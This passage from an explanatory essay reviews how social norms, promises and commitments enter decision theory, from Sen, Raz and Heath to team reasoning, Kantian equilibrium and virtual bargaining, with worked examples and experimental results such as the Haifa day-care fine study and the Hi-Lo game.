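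Other people's behaviour can also threaten someone's identity. Akerlof and Kranton suggest that some men harass women who take traditionally male jobs because the women's presence makes them feel less masculine. A rating of appropriateness that everyone shares would miss this, since the same action means different things to different people. But identities are harder to measure than ratings. An economist explains very little by deciding after the event that the first nurse identified with her job and the second did not.

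Valerio Capraro, Joseph Halpern and Matjaž Perc argue in *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2024) that utility should sometimes depend on how the options are described. In one of the experiments behind their view, Capraro and Andrea Vanzo had players in a dictator game choose between taking 50 cents themselves and letting a stranger have it. The money was the same for everyone, but the words describing the options ranged from "steal" to "donate", and this changed how many people were generous. A separate group's ratings of how right or wrong each word sounded could explain the pattern.

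Capraro and other colleagues later applied sentiment analysis, which scores how positive or negative a text is, to 61 sets of dictator game instructions. The scores helped explain how much people gave, even after accounting for the payoffs.

In many cases the words probably matter because they affect what seems appropriate, so this approach overlaps with Krupka and Weber's. "Steal" implies that the money already belongs to someone else. If it does, the word gives the dictator relevant information, which a sensible person should take into account. In Capraro and Vanzo's experiment, though, she learned nothing new about the money from the word. A utility function that includes the wording can predict her choice, but it would be odd to advise her to be less generous because someone rewrote the instructions.

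### Does a norm term explain why people comply?

Krupka and Weber acknowledge that they assume people care about norms and do not try to explain why. Their formula still does more than give compliance a new name, because it explains why people behave differently in two games with the same payoffs. Similarly, a doctor who knows that a patient is allergic to nuts can explain why one meal made her ill and another didn't, without knowing why she has the allergy. Because other people gave the ratings beforehand, Hodgson's complaint that a utility theory can fit any behaviour has much less force here.

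We learn less from the formula about the person herself. One dictator might share because she thinks it is right, another because she would feel embarrassed not to, and a third because she automatically does what people expect. All three could have the same γ, but they would behave differently from one another if they could slip away unnoticed, or if they came to think the norm was bad.

Zvonimir Bašić and Eugenio Verrina have separated some of these motives by asking people both what they themselves think is right and what they think others consider appropriate. In several games, people's own standards predicted their behaviour even after accounting for the social norm and the money. This supports Anderson's view that people comply with norms partly because they accept them. A utility function can include a person's own standards as another term, but it then models more than her response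 to other people's opinions.

Krupka and Weber suggest that norms influence people partly through rewards and punishments and partly through the emotions people feel when they follow or break them. Anderson's reply to Sugden applies here too, because she thinks emotions are based on judgements. If feeling guilty gives a dictator a reason to share, so does judging that keeping the money is wrong.

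Some guilt fits this argument badly, because people can feel guilty about breaking a rule they no longer believe in. Someone who has left a strict religion may feel this when she first works on the Sabbath, and perhaps some of the people who waited at red lights on a screen felt a little of it. A norm term can represent guilt about breaking a rule whether or not the person believes in the rule, because it leaves out her beliefs. For the same reason, we can't use it to predict which guilt would disappear if she thought the matter through. In using the term, we also assume that enough money would make up for breaking any norm, but not everyone thinks about promises that way.

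## Norms and commitments as limits on what may be chosen

Ines has promised to drive a friend to the airport on Saturday morning when a neighbour offers her €50 to help him paint a fence at the same time. On Krupka and Weber's formula, she would compare the value of the money with the value of doing what people consider appropriate. But she may just tell him that she can't because she promised, without asking herself whether €50 is enough. Some philosophers and economists think that norms often work this way, by ruling out options or stopping certain reasons from counting, rather than by adding one more reason to weigh against the others.

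### Sympathy and commitment

In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen distinguished two ways people depart from self-interest. If the thought of torture makes someone ill and she therefore tries to stop it, she acts from sympathy, because the victim's welfare affects her own. If she feels no worse for knowing about it but thinks it wrong and is ready to help stop it, she acts from commitment. Sympathy fits easily into a utility function, but commitment is harder to include because a committed person may choose an option she expects to leave her worse off than another she had.

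Sen illustrated the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and is angry when he takes the large one. The second boy asks which apple the first would have taken, and the first says the small one. The second replies that the first boy has nothing to complain about, since he got the small one. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, he has lost nothing. His anger suggests that he wanted the large apple and would have left it because he thought he should.

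A defender of expected utility theory can redescribe the outcomes and say that the boy prefers a small apple he politely chose to a small apple that a greedy companion left him. According to Peacock, Geoffrey Brennan has also doubted that the story illustrates commitment. Peacock contrasts different models of following a norm and stresses that Sen means a choice against one's own preferences. The redescription fits what the boy does, but it leaves out that he would have been sorry to give up the large apple.

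Sen complained that economists use one ranking to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her idea of what she should do and her actual choices. He wrote that someone who had no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". He proposed that people also rank their rankings. For example, a man who enjoys meat but wishes he had a vegetarian's tastes ranks dinners one way but thinks it would be better to rank them another way.

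### Reasons that shut out other reasons

In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), Joseph Raz gave a more exact account of how a commitment affects deliberation. He argued that some reasons, which he called exclusionary, are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. In one of his examples, Colin has promised his wife that he will consider only their son's interests when deciding about the boy's education. Choosing an expensive school would leave Colin unable to give up his job and write a book. He can still reject the school, but his promise excludes the book as a reason for doing so.

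For Raz, a promise or a rule is both a reason to do something and a reason to disregard some of the considerations against doing it. Which considerations it excludes depends on the promise or rule. Ines's promise to her friend excludes the €50 and her wish to stay in bed, but not an injured child's need for a lift to hospital.

The legal theorist Stephen Perry suggested that excluding a reason is an extreme case of giving it less weight than usual. Even if he is right, excluding money as a reason differs from adding weight to the promise. If money has no weight in Ines's decision, it still has none when the neighbour offers ten times as much, whereas a high enough offer can outweigh a promise with a fixed weight.

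Anderson makes a related proposal that each person has several rankings of priorities, one as a private individual and others as a citizen, an employee or a relative. A member of Congress may privately want a spending bill to pass because it will make her rich, but she cannot offer this to Congress as a reason. Anderson compares reason to a judge who decides which ranking has authority in a given context, rather than to a pair of scales. She thinks that only a hermit, or the subject of a single totalitarian group, could merge all their rankings into one.

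Anderson uses this idea to explain a survey by Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee. About half the residents of a possible nuclear waste site in Switzerland said they would accept it, but only about a quarter did so when the researchers mentioned compensation. Frey thought the money reduced people's sense of control and damaged their self-esteem. Anderson thinks that residents had been asking themselves, as Swiss citizens, where the country should put waste that has to go somewhere, and that the mention of compensation led them to ask instead how much a clean town was worth to them.

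Her account is less helpful when two roles both have authority. Suppose a nurse's shift is over and her son is waiting outside his school, but a patient has just collapsed and nobody else is on the ward. She has to decide as both a nurse and a mother, and the obvious way is to compare how much the patient and the boy stand to lose, which looks like weighing even if a judge does it.

### Filtering the menu

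Joseph Heath tried to build norms into decision theory in *Following the Rules* (2008). He added principles to the theory's beliefs and desires, and these principles apply directly to actions. As Tippit (2014) explains in *Modeling exogenous moral norms*, a person following Heath's procedure first rules out the options she believes are impossible, then those the norms forbid, and chooses the one with the best prospects from the rest.

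If K is the menu of possible options and F(K) is the set of options in K that the norms permit, the rule has two steps:

1. Find F(K).
2. Choose the option x in F(K) with the highest expected utility.

If the norms forbid the same options on every menu, the rule can be hard to tell apart from ordinary maximising. When outcomes are certain and at least one permitted option is available, ranking every forbidden option below every permitted one leads to the same choices. But what the norms forbid may depend on the menu, as it does for the polite guest, and a filter can represent this without giving the apple two different utilities.

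The rule gives no answer when F(K) is empty, for instance because Ines has carelessly promised two friends a lift for the same time. Timur Kuran calls this moral overload. In his model, total utility is the ordinary utility of an option plus a moral term, which is negative when a person falls short of her values, even if she couldn't have lived up to them. So Ines can choose the less bad option and still feel guilty. Anderson objects that the model trades values off against preferences, although Kuran had said that people experience values as obligations they do not trade off.

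The same thing happens in a formula that Heath gives for his own theory. The value of an action a is

v(a) = n(a) + EU(a),

where n(a) is how appropriate the action is and EU(a) is its expected utility. In his example, three actions have appropriateness scores of 10, 6 and 0 and expected utilities of 3.2, 5 and 5.8. Their values are therefore 13.2, 11 and 5.8, and the person chooses the first, although the third has the best expected outcome. Tippit reads the score of 0 as barring the third action. But if its expected utility rose to 14, it would win. A review of *Following the Rules* also describes Heath's norms as having a weight that can outbalance desires, so his theory is not consistently a filter.

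Heath thinks that no rational person can reject norms altogether, because anyone who asks whether it is rational to be moral is already following norms of reasoning. The reviewer answers that he has known people who were committed to reasoning well but not to any morality worthy of the name.

### Raising the price of a promise

Suppose the neighbour keeps raising his offer. If Ines gives keeping her promise a weight equal to €300, she will break it once he offers more than that. If her promise works as a filter that allows for emergencies, his offers make no difference. The table also includes a case in which an injured child needs a lift to hospital. Suppose Ines would give up €200 to provide this lift if she had made no promise.

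| What Ines could do instead | Promise with a weight of €300 | Promise as a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Paint the fence for €50 | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Paint the fence for €350 | Breaks it | Keeps it |
| Paint the fence for €10,000 | Breaks it | Keeps it |
| Take the child to hospital, worth €200 to her | Keeps it | Breaks it |

Each model can allow a promise to be broken where the other does not, because the weight model depends on how much is at stake and the filter model on the kind of reason for breaking it. A defender of weights can reply that a promise weighs less in an emergency, and the friend would agree, but this makes the promise's weight depend on the kind of reason against it, which is much of what Raz was saying.

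Isaac (1995), in *Morality, Maximization, and Economic Behavior*, defends including morality in an extended utility function, though he concedes that people's moral rules may not fit together, which would make their behaviour inconsistent. One could reply to the table that a very large weight works like a filter. If Ines's promise had a weight of €1 million, no offer a neighbour would make could tempt her.

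However, a very large weight affects what Ines does about risk. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that her car won't start on Saturday. The expected loss from failing her friend would be 0.001 × €1,000,000 = €1,000, so she should be willing to pay €900 to have a second car waiting in the street. Hardly anyone who says that a promise is a promise would do this. The two models also give different answers when breaking one promise today would ensure that Ines keeps two equally serious ones next week. Under any weight, however large, she should break it, while a filter on today's options rules that out.

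The filter is hard to apply when outcomes are uncertain. Every drive to the airport might go wrong, so a rule against taking any chance of breaking a promise would leave Ines with no permitted options. The rule therefore needs a limit on acceptable risk, and any exact limit will seem arbitrary.

It is also hard to believe in a filter that no sum of money could affect, since most people would leave a friend to find a taxi for €10 million. In a model that Tippit discusses, Eyal Zamir and Barak Medina let good consequences override a constraint once the benefits exceed the costs by a large enough amount, K. With only two options, this predicts the same choices as giving the norm a weight of K, but the person thinks differently because she doesn't start comparing benefits until a great deal is at stake.

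The economist David Rose argues that a large society needs people who have principles as well as concern for others. If Ines could safely underpay her taxes by €100 in a country of ten million people, each resident would lose a thousandth of a cent. Rose thinks that guilt about harming people fades when the harm is spread so thinly, but that guilt about cheating does not. In Tippit's account of Rose's model, a big enough gain can still outweigh guilt about cheating.

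### Keeping to a plan

Ines owes the drive to her friend, but philosophers disagree about whether a plan that concerns nobody else can also limit what a person may rationally choose. The standard test is a puzzle that Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A billionaire offers you $1 million if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a brain scanner detects the intention, you will receive the money before the time comes to drink, and you will keep it even if you don't drink. You may not arrange a penalty for failing to drink.

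You would gladly spend a day in bed for $1 million. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin can only make you ill. You know this tonight, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink it.

Swindal (2013), in *Norms and Causes*, reports that Heath thinks forming the intention is logically impossible. For Heath, what someone intends depends on the commitments that people acknowledge and ascribe to one another, so there is no inner fact for a scanner to find. Swindal assumes that the intention is possible, and complains that Heath's theory says too little about how an individual comes to act.

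David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that people can gain by being willing to carry out such commitments. Suppose the traders who exchange parcels are honest only with people they take to be honest. Honest traders always recognise one another, and they spot a cheat with probability d. A cheat gets 5 if undetected and 1 if detected, an average of 5(1 − d) + d, or 5 − 4d. Honest traders get 3 from each other, so they do better than cheats if d is above ½. Gauthier concluded that if it is rational to have this disposition, it is also rational to act on it.

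Derek Parfit denied the last step. He borrowed an example from Thomas Schelling, in which an armed robber threatens a man's children to make him open his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. Similarly, an honest disposition may be worth having even if sending the goods is a mistake once the other trader has judged you trustworthy.

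Darwall (2022) traces the disagreement between Parfit and Gauthier to their different starting points. Parfit begins with what an action should achieve, while Gauthier's attack partly reflects a tradition that begins with an ideal of the rational person and asks how that person would act. *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* finds important problems in Gauthier's version but defends a revised one, arguing that it better serves the purposes for which people actually use the idea of rationality.

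In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen defended what he called "resolute choice", the ability to carry out a plan because one has adopted it. A resolute person gets the money, drinks the toxin and becomes ill, while someone who reconsiders at each step never gets the money. Gauthier later added the condition that you should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never adopted it. Drinking the toxin meets this condition, but carrying out a ruinous threat that failed to deter anyone does not.

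The main objection, which Gustafsson raises against planning as an escape from his money pumps, is that it is irrational to act against your present preference. This is hard to answer in the toxin case. Being resolute has already earned you the money, and you would keep all of it if you poured the toxin away. McClennen can reply that a resolute person comes to prefer drinking because she planned to, but then she is no longer acting against her preference.

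Michael Bratman's view seems more convincing because it treats the toxin differently from ordinary temptation. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argued that people with limited time and attention need plans to coordinate their activities. Once Ines plans to be at the airport at nine, she stops considering anything that would make her late. Bratman called this a filter on options, and it works only if she doesn't keep reconsidering the plan.

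In later work he added that people should consider how they will feel about the plan afterwards. Suppose Ines has decided to have one glass of wine before giving a talk, but at dinner she would rather have two. By the end of the evening she will be glad if she stopped at one, which gives her a reason to keep to her plan even though she now prefers the second glass. Someone who drinks the toxin when the money is already in her account will wish she hadn't, so she has no such reason to keep to hers. Critics can object that Ines's future gladness matters only if she cares about it at dinner. But she does care about the talk then, and the second glass may distract her from it.

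### The fine at the day-care centre

If a norm keeps people from considering an option, putting a price on it may lead them to consider it. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, where parents sometimes arrived late and a teacher had to wait with their children. They recorded late arrivals for 20 weeks. From the fifth week, six of the centres fined parents 10 shekels, less than $3, for each child they collected more than ten minutes late. Over the next few weeks, lateness rose to about twice its earlier level at these centres but did not rise at the other four. Lateness stayed high at the six centres after they dropped the fine in week 17.

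Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they shouldn't abuse, and came to see it as a service they could buy. This fits Anderson's account of the waste site. But Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that involves no norm. Before the fine, parents didn't know how the centre would react if they were often late. They learned from the small fine that nothing worse would happen, and they still knew this after the centre dropped the fine.

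Ten centres in one city are too few to show how often fines backfire. Parents would presumably have come on time if the fine had been 500 shekels. In a 2011 review, Gneezy, Stephan Meier and Pedro Rey-Biel concluded that incentives sometimes work as intended and sometimes crowd out other motives, depending on how they are designed and what they are for. Fines may also backfire outside nurseries. In 2010 Tor Helge Holmås and colleagues reported that patients in Norway stayed in hospital longer when local authorities had to pay fines for failing to find them places in care.

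### Keeping promises to strangers

Christoph Vanberg (2008) tested whether people keep promises because they feel bound by them or because they don't want to disappoint anyone. Pairs of participants exchanged messages, knowing that one of them would later become the dictator. The dictator could keep €14 and leave the other with nothing, or take €10 and give the other a five-in-six chance of €12. Many people promised to be generous. Vanberg then gave half the dictators a new partner. These dictators could read what someone else had promised the new partner, who didn't know about the switch and so expected as much as the old partner did.

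Nearly three-quarters of the dictators who had made a promise and kept the same partner were generous, compared with just over half of those given a new partner who had received a promise from somebody else. If dictators had cared only about what their partner expected, the two groups should have behaved alike, so people seem to treat their own word as binding. In 2017, however, Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer found that people who had made a promise were also more generous when they believed the other person expected more of them.

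About a quarter of Vanberg's dictators broke their promises to gain €4, so at least for them, a promise was not a filter. Vanberg didn't vary how much money dictators gave up by keeping a promise, but an earlier experiment by Gneezy (2005) varied how much participants gave up by telling the truth. When a lie would cost a stranger $10, 17% of participants lied to gain $1 and 52% lied to gain $10. If everyone had treated honesty as a filter, the larger reward would have made no difference. The participants could still have included some people who would never lie for money and others who would lie only for more than $1.

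### Choosing not to know

Some people who observe a norm also look for ways around it. In *Moral Preferences, Moral Constraints, and Self-Serving Biases* (1995), Rabin argues that we should expect this if morality is a constraint on pursuing self-interest rather than something people want for its own sake.

Suppose a factory owner would gain 0.4 from a new process that has a 30% chance of doing harm of size 1 to the neighbours. An owner who weighs the harm against her gain values the process at 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so she uses it. She would accept a free test that shows whether the process is harmful, because she could then use it only if it is safe. The chance of that is 70%, so with the test she can expect 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28.

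Another owner follows the rule that she may not use a process if the chance of harm is above 40%. She may currently use it, and she gets the full 0.4. She will avoid the test because a bad result would force her to stop, which would cut what she gets to 0.28 on average. Tippit notes that the two owners would make the same decision whatever the chance of harm if neither could learn more. Rabin adds that outsiders can improve people's conduct by forcing certain information on them, or by getting them to think through their principles before they know where their interests lie.

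Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007) found behaviour like the second owner's. In their basic game, a dictator chose either $6 for herself and $1 for a stranger, or $5 for each of them. About 74% chose the equal split. In another version, the dictator still got $6 from the first option and $5 from the second, but she didn't know which option gave the stranger $5 and which gave him $1. The two possibilities were equally likely, and she could find out for free by clicking a button. About 44% didn't click. Among dictators for whom the payoffs were in fact the same as in the basic game, only 38% chose the equal split.

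A dictator who cares enough about the stranger to give up $1 when she knows it will bring him $4 should always click to find out whether it will. The results therefore count against the idea that generosity in the basic game came mainly from concern about what strangers receive. They also count against a simple filter that requires people to find out what is fair. A norm such as "don't knowingly take a dollar at a stranger's expense" fits the results better, because people can satisfy it by not finding out.

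The groups were small, with 32 dictators in the version with hidden payoffs, but later experiments support the result. In 2023, Linh Vu and colleagues combined data from more than 6,500 people and found that about 40% avoided the information, and that the chance to avoid it made people less altruistic. Some of those who avoided it may have been in a hurry. Zachary Grossman found that far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to click to avoid the information instead of clicking to see it. The dictators who looked and then gave up a dollar are better candidates for commitment in Sen's sense, although sympathy would also have led them to look.

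## Deciding as a member of a group

A person who refuses to trade her promise for other gains is still asking what she should do as an individual. Some philosophers and economists think that people can also ask what "we" should do, and then each do their part. Much of their argument rests on an easy game that almost everyone gets right.

### A game with an obvious answer

Ines and a friend agreed to meet for lunch but forgot to say where, and neither can reach the other. They always go to one of two cafés, High and Low, and both prefer High. The table gives their payoffs, with Ines's first.

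| | Friend goes to High | Friend goes to Low |
|---|---|---|
| Ines goes to High | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Ines goes to Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this game Hi-Lo. Colman, Pulford and Rose report in *Collective rationality in interactive decisions* (2008) that almost everyone chose High in one experiment. But it is surprisingly hard to explain why High is the rational choice.

If Ines thinks her friend will go to High with probability q, going to High is worth 2q to her and going to Low is worth 1 − q, so she should go to High if q is above one third. But q depends on her friend, who is in the same position and will go to High only if she thinks Ines is likely enough to go there. Each should go where the other will go, so both going to High and both going to Low are equilibria, though Low is worse for both of them.

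Caring about each other doesn't help the players. Colman and colleagues imagine a player who gives her own payoff a weight of 60% and the other player's a weight of 40%. Meeting at High is then worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2 to her, as before. Because the two payoffs are equal in every cell of the table, the value of each outcome stays the same however she divides the weight between them, and a dislike of inequality makes no difference either.

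Ines could guess that her friend is equally likely to go to either café, which makes High worth 1 and Low worth 0.5. Colman and colleagues object that if this were a good argument for going to High, her friend would see that too and certainly go to High, so the guess would be wrong. Their objection applies to perfectly rational players who know that they are both perfectly rational. Real people may make the guess anyway, or expect the other person to choose High because they have seen others choose it.

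### From "I" to "we"

Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, set out another way to reach the obvious answer, called team reasoning. Ines would reason like this:

1. She sees the choice as a problem for the two of them, and they both know that her friend sees it that way too.
2. She ranks the four combinations of choices by how good they are for the pair.
3. She finds that one combination, in which both go to High, is better than all the others.
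4. She does her part in it by going to High.

Ines doesn't need to predict her friend's choice before making her own, so she avoids the circle of expectations. If two combinations had been equally good, she could not have used this reasoning to choose between them. Gold and Sugden point out that ordinary individual reasoning is the special case in which the team has one member. They still take rationality to mean choosing suitable means to an end, but that end can belong to a group.

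Team reasoning can also lead the traders who exchange parcels to send the goods. Gold and Sugden report that usually between 40% and 50% of people cooperate when they play a prisoner's dilemma once, anonymously and for money. Concern for each other's payoffs could explain this cooperation, but it isn't always enough to produce it. Suppose each trader gets 8 from an honest exchange and 6 if both send empty boxes, while a trader who cheats an honest partner gets 10 and the partner gets 0. Suppose also that both traders care only about their average payoff, which is 8 when both send the goods, 5 when only one does and 6 when neither does. Each should then send the goods if the other will, and an empty box if the other won't. Their concern for each other has turned the dilemma into a version of Hi-Lo, in which they still need a reason to expect the better equilibrium.

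The game theorist Ken Binmore thinks that anyone who defends cooperation in a one-off prisoner's dilemma has analysed the wrong game, because a player who prefers to cooperate does not have the payoffs that define that game. Gold and Sugden answer that the payoffs represent what she wants when she acts as an individual, and that she may want something else when she acts as one of a pair. Their proposal is more radical than Sen's idea of commitment, because Sen's committed person still chooses as an individual.

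### Frames, assurance and joint commitment

The economist Michael Bacharach thought that whether people see a problem as "ours" depends on psychology. In *Beyond Individual Choice*, which Gold and Sugden edited after his death and published in 2006, he compared the prisoner's dilemma to the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. A trader tends to think of "us" if she notices that both traders would do better by being honest, and of "me" if she notices that the other could cheat her. In Hi-Lo nobody can gain at the other's expense, so nearly everyone thinks of "us".

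This would explain why some people find it obvious that one should cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and others find it equally obvious that one should defect. It also leaves a team reasoner unsure whether her partner is one too, so Bacharach developed a version for uncertain membership, called circumspect team reasoning. Let ω be the probability that any one player sees the problem as "ours", and assume that anyone who doesn't will defect. A team reasoner looks for the best plan for the pair, knowing that only team reasoners will follow it.

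Suppose the plan is that every team reasoner sends the goods. Both traders send them with probability ω², exactly one does with probability 2ω(1 − ω), and neither does with probability (1 − ω)². With average payoffs of 8, 5 and 6, the plan is worth

8ω² + 5 × 2ω(1 − ω) + 6(1 − ω)² = 6 − 2ω + 4ω².

If both always cheat, the average is 6, so sending the goods is the better plan when ω is above ½. For example, it averages 6.96 when ω is 0.8 and 5.76 when ω is 0.3.

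The result is less attractive with the traders' original payoffs. Each trader gets €3 if both are honest and €1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets €5 and the other gets nothing, so their average is €2.50, which is better than the €1 they would average if both cheated. So a team reasoner should send the goods even if she is almost certain that the other trader will cheat her.

Robert Sugden's own theory avoids this. He thinks team reasoning involves reciprocity, and that people do their part only if they have reason to believe that the others reason the same way and will do theirs. Gold and Sugden compare this to ratifying a treaty that comes into force once enough countries have signed. This belief can come from experience. For example, someone who lives where people usually give directions to strangers has evidence that others will do their part in such practices. Sugden doesn't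 claim that reason requires anyone to think this way, only that many people do.

Sugden's version fits the everyday idea of cooperation better, but it has less of an advantage over standard game theory in Hi-Lo. If Ines has seen enough people choose High to feel assured, she can also conclude by ordinary individual reasoning that she should choose it. Sugden can reply that she may have learned how people reason, which would help her in games she has never seen anyone play.

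An experiment by Francesco Guala, Luigi Mittone and Matteo Ploner, published in 2013, supports the importance of assurance. They divided people into groups and had them play a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Being in the same group consistently increased cooperation only when this was common knowledge between the players. If group membership worked just by making a person think of "us", it should have had much the same effect when only she knew they were in the same group.

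The philosopher Margaret Gilbert gives people's commitments to one another a larger role. In *On Social Facts* (1989), she argued that people can form a "plural subject" by openly expressing that they are ready to do something together. Suppose Ines and her friend set out on a walk together, and halfway round Ines turns back without a word. Her friend is entitled to complain, even if neither made an explicit promise. Gilbert thinks Ines's obligation to her friend is part of what it means to do something together, whether or not any moral rule requires it.

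Bacharach's theory doesn't explain why the friend may complain, since nobody is to blame for seeing a rabbit where she used to see a duck. Gilbert's theory is less help with strangers in a laboratory, who cooperate without having expressed any readiness to each other. Some cases fit both theories. When someone asks "Would you like to dance?", Gilbert can treat the question as a first step towards a joint commitment, and Bacharach as a way to get the other person thinking about what the two of them could do.

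### What if everybody did that?

People can reach similar conclusions without thinking of themselves as a team, by asking what would happen if everyone acted as they do. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull put this question into a utility function in 2013. Let π(x, y) be a person's payoff when she does x and the other person does y. Her utility is

U(x, y) = (1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x).

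The first part is her actual payoff, and the second is the payoff she would get if the other person acted as she does. The weight κ runs from 0, for someone who cares only about her actual payoff, to 1, for someone who cares only about the imagined one. Alger and Weibull called people with this utility function *Homo moralis*. They showed that evolution can favour such people when those who behave alike are more likely to meet one another, as relatives and neighbours often are.

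In Hi-Lo, suppose Ines expects her friend to go to Low. Going there too gives her (1 − κ) × 1 + κ × 1 = 1. Going to High gives her (1 − κ) × 0 + κ × 2 = 2κ, which is more than 1 if κ is above ½. With a weight that high, she goes to High whatever she expects. If both friends have a κ above ½, meeting at Low is no longer an equilibrium.

But she would also go to High if she knew that her friend was waiting at Low, and they would both eat alone. A team reasoner of Sugden's kind would not do this, because she acts on the best joint plan only if she expects the other person to do so too.

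The formula also makes an odd prediction about the traders with their original payoffs. A trader whose κ is 0.4 cheats a partner she expects to be honest, because cheating is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 and sending the goods is worth 3. But she sends the goods to a partner she expects to cheat, because that is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and sending an empty box is worth 1. Most people would do the reverse, being honest with honest traders and refusing to let a cheat exploit them. A trader whose κ is above ½ is honest with both.

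The economist John Roemer keeps people's preferences the same but changes how they choose. In a symmetric game like Hi-Lo, each person chooses the action she would most like everyone to take. When people do different amounts of something, each asks whether she would prefer everyone to increase or decrease their amount by the same proportion. If nobody would, they are in what Roemer calls a Kantian equilibrium.

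Suppose two people fish in a lake, and each catches 12 fish an hour, minus one fish an hour for every hour they fish in total. If each does what is best for herself given the other's hours, both fish for 4 hours and catch 16 fish each. If both fished for 3 hours, they would catch 18 each, and neither would want them both to fish more or less. So 3 hours each is a Kantian equilibrium. Fishing for 2 and 4 hours is also a Kantian equilibrium, since the total is the same, but then they catch 12 and 24 fish. Following Roemer's rule keeps these two from overfishing, but the rule doesn't determine how to share the lake fairly.

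Psychologists have tested whether people think in this way when they make moral judgements. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) asked participants about actions that do harm only if many people do them. In one story, John, a fisherman, is considering a new hook that would let him catch more fish. The lake could sustain one person using the hook, but not everybody in the village. Most participants thought it was acceptable for John to use the hook when nobody else was interested in it, but participants judged it wrong when others were interested and had decided against using it.

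John would be the only person using the hook in both versions, so his fishing would do no more harm in one than in the other. Participants seemed to be asking what would happen if everyone who wanted to use the hook felt free to do so. Levine and colleagues built a mathematical model of this reasoning, which predicted how judgements would change with the number of people interested in using the hook and the number who could use it before the lake suffered. According to MIT News, children as young as 4 can reason this way. They tended to say it was fine for a child to take a stone from a path if nobody else wanted one, but wrong if lots of children did.

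This version of the question differs from Alger and Weibull's, which assumes that the other person does the same thing whether or not he wants to. Nobody thinks it wrong to become a dentist, even though there would be no food if everyone did. Levine and colleagues can explain this easily, because few people want to be dentists.

Levine's experiments concern judgements about a fictional fisherman. In 2024, Boris van Leeuwen and Alger published a study of people's own choices with money at stake. They used several simple games to estimate how much each participant cared about other people's payoffs and how much weight each gave to universalising. Participants differed widely, and the two motives together described them well.

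### What they would have agreed

Asking what would happen if everybody did the same can lead to a bad choice when people need to do different things. Suppose Ines's phone call with a friend is cut off. If both ring back, both lines are busy, and if both wait, neither rings. Ines can solve this by universalising a rule, such as "whoever made the call rings back", but she still needs a way to choose the rule.

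Jennifer Misyak and Nick Chater proposed in 2014 that people imagine what they would agree to if they could talk it over, and act as if they had agreed to it. They call this virtual bargaining. Ines and her friend would probably agree that the original caller should ring back, and they would certainly agree to meet at High. Unlike team reasoners, virtual bargainers don't need a shared aim. Each keeps her own interests, and the imagined agreement must be one both could accept.

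They must also consider whether the other person would keep to the agreement. Misyak and Chater tested the theory with the Boobytrap game, a prisoner's dilemma with an extra option that lets players protect themselves against being cheated. Participants' choices fitted virtual bargaining well but did not match the game's equilibrium.

In 2016 Misyak, Chater and Takao Noguchi showed how quickly people can reach such unspoken agreements. One player could see which boxes contained bananas and which contained scorpions, and could place tokens on boxes to help a partner decide which to open. The natural way to use a token is to mark a banana. But if there are more bananas than tokens and only one scorpion, marking the scorpion is more useful. Pairs often switched the meaning of the token when circumstances changed, although they could not discuss it. If they had followed past practice out of habit,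 they would have kept the old meaning.

In experiments published in 2024, Levine, Chater and colleagues found that people use the same kind of reasoning to judge when someone may break a rule. People's judgements partly followed what the person affected would have agreed to, and neither a fixed rule nor the overall consequences could explain the results. Some of these researchers have since developed this idea into a broader theory called resource-rational contractualism.

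### Thinking as a team or one step ahead

Colman and colleagues designed two experiments to test team reasoning directly. In both, 81 people, mostly students at the University of Leicester, chose between options that gave money to themselves and a partner they couldn't identify. In the first experiment, each person's choice set a payment to herself and a payment to her partner, and she also received whatever her partner's choice gave her. One option always gave the pair the most money in total, and another gave the chooser the most.

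When the story was about raising money for charity, 59% of participants chose the option that was best for the pair and 35% chose the one that was best for themselves. When it was about a game of poker, 22% chose the best option for the pair and 59% chose the best one for themselves. Participants kept the money in both cases. Compared with the selfish option, the best option for the pair cost the chooser £1 in both stories, but it raised the pair's total by £2 in the poker story and only £1 in the charity story. So the difference in choices probably came from the story, as Bacharach would expect.

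However, this doesn't show that people were reasoning as a team. *Nash equilibrium, team reasoning and cognitive hierarchy theory*, a published comment on the research, points out that a generous individual would have made the same choices. Someone who wanted the pair to earn as much as possible could pick the option with the highest total without considering what the partner would do.

In the second experiment, the same people played five two-player games with no story. In every game, the pair did best if both chose C, but the only equilibrium was for both to choose E. In Game 1, for example, each player got £8 if both chose C and £6 if both chose E, but a player could get £9 by choosing D if her partner chose C.

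The main alternative to team reasoning as an explanation of these choices is cognitive hierarchy theory, which says that people think only a few steps ahead. In a simple version, the least strategic players choose at random. Players one step above them choose the best reply to a random choice, and players at each higher step choose the best reply to the players below them. This theory easily explains Hi-Lo, since High is the best reply to someone who picks a café at random. The table shows the best reply to a random choice in each of the five games, along with what people chose.

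| Game | Best reply to a random choice | Chose C | Chose D | Chose E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | 53% | 32% | 15% |
| 2 | E | 57% | 4% | 40% |
| 3 | C or D | 56% | 40% | 5% |
| 4 | C | 86% | 6% | 7% |
| 5 | E | 54% | 0% | 46% |

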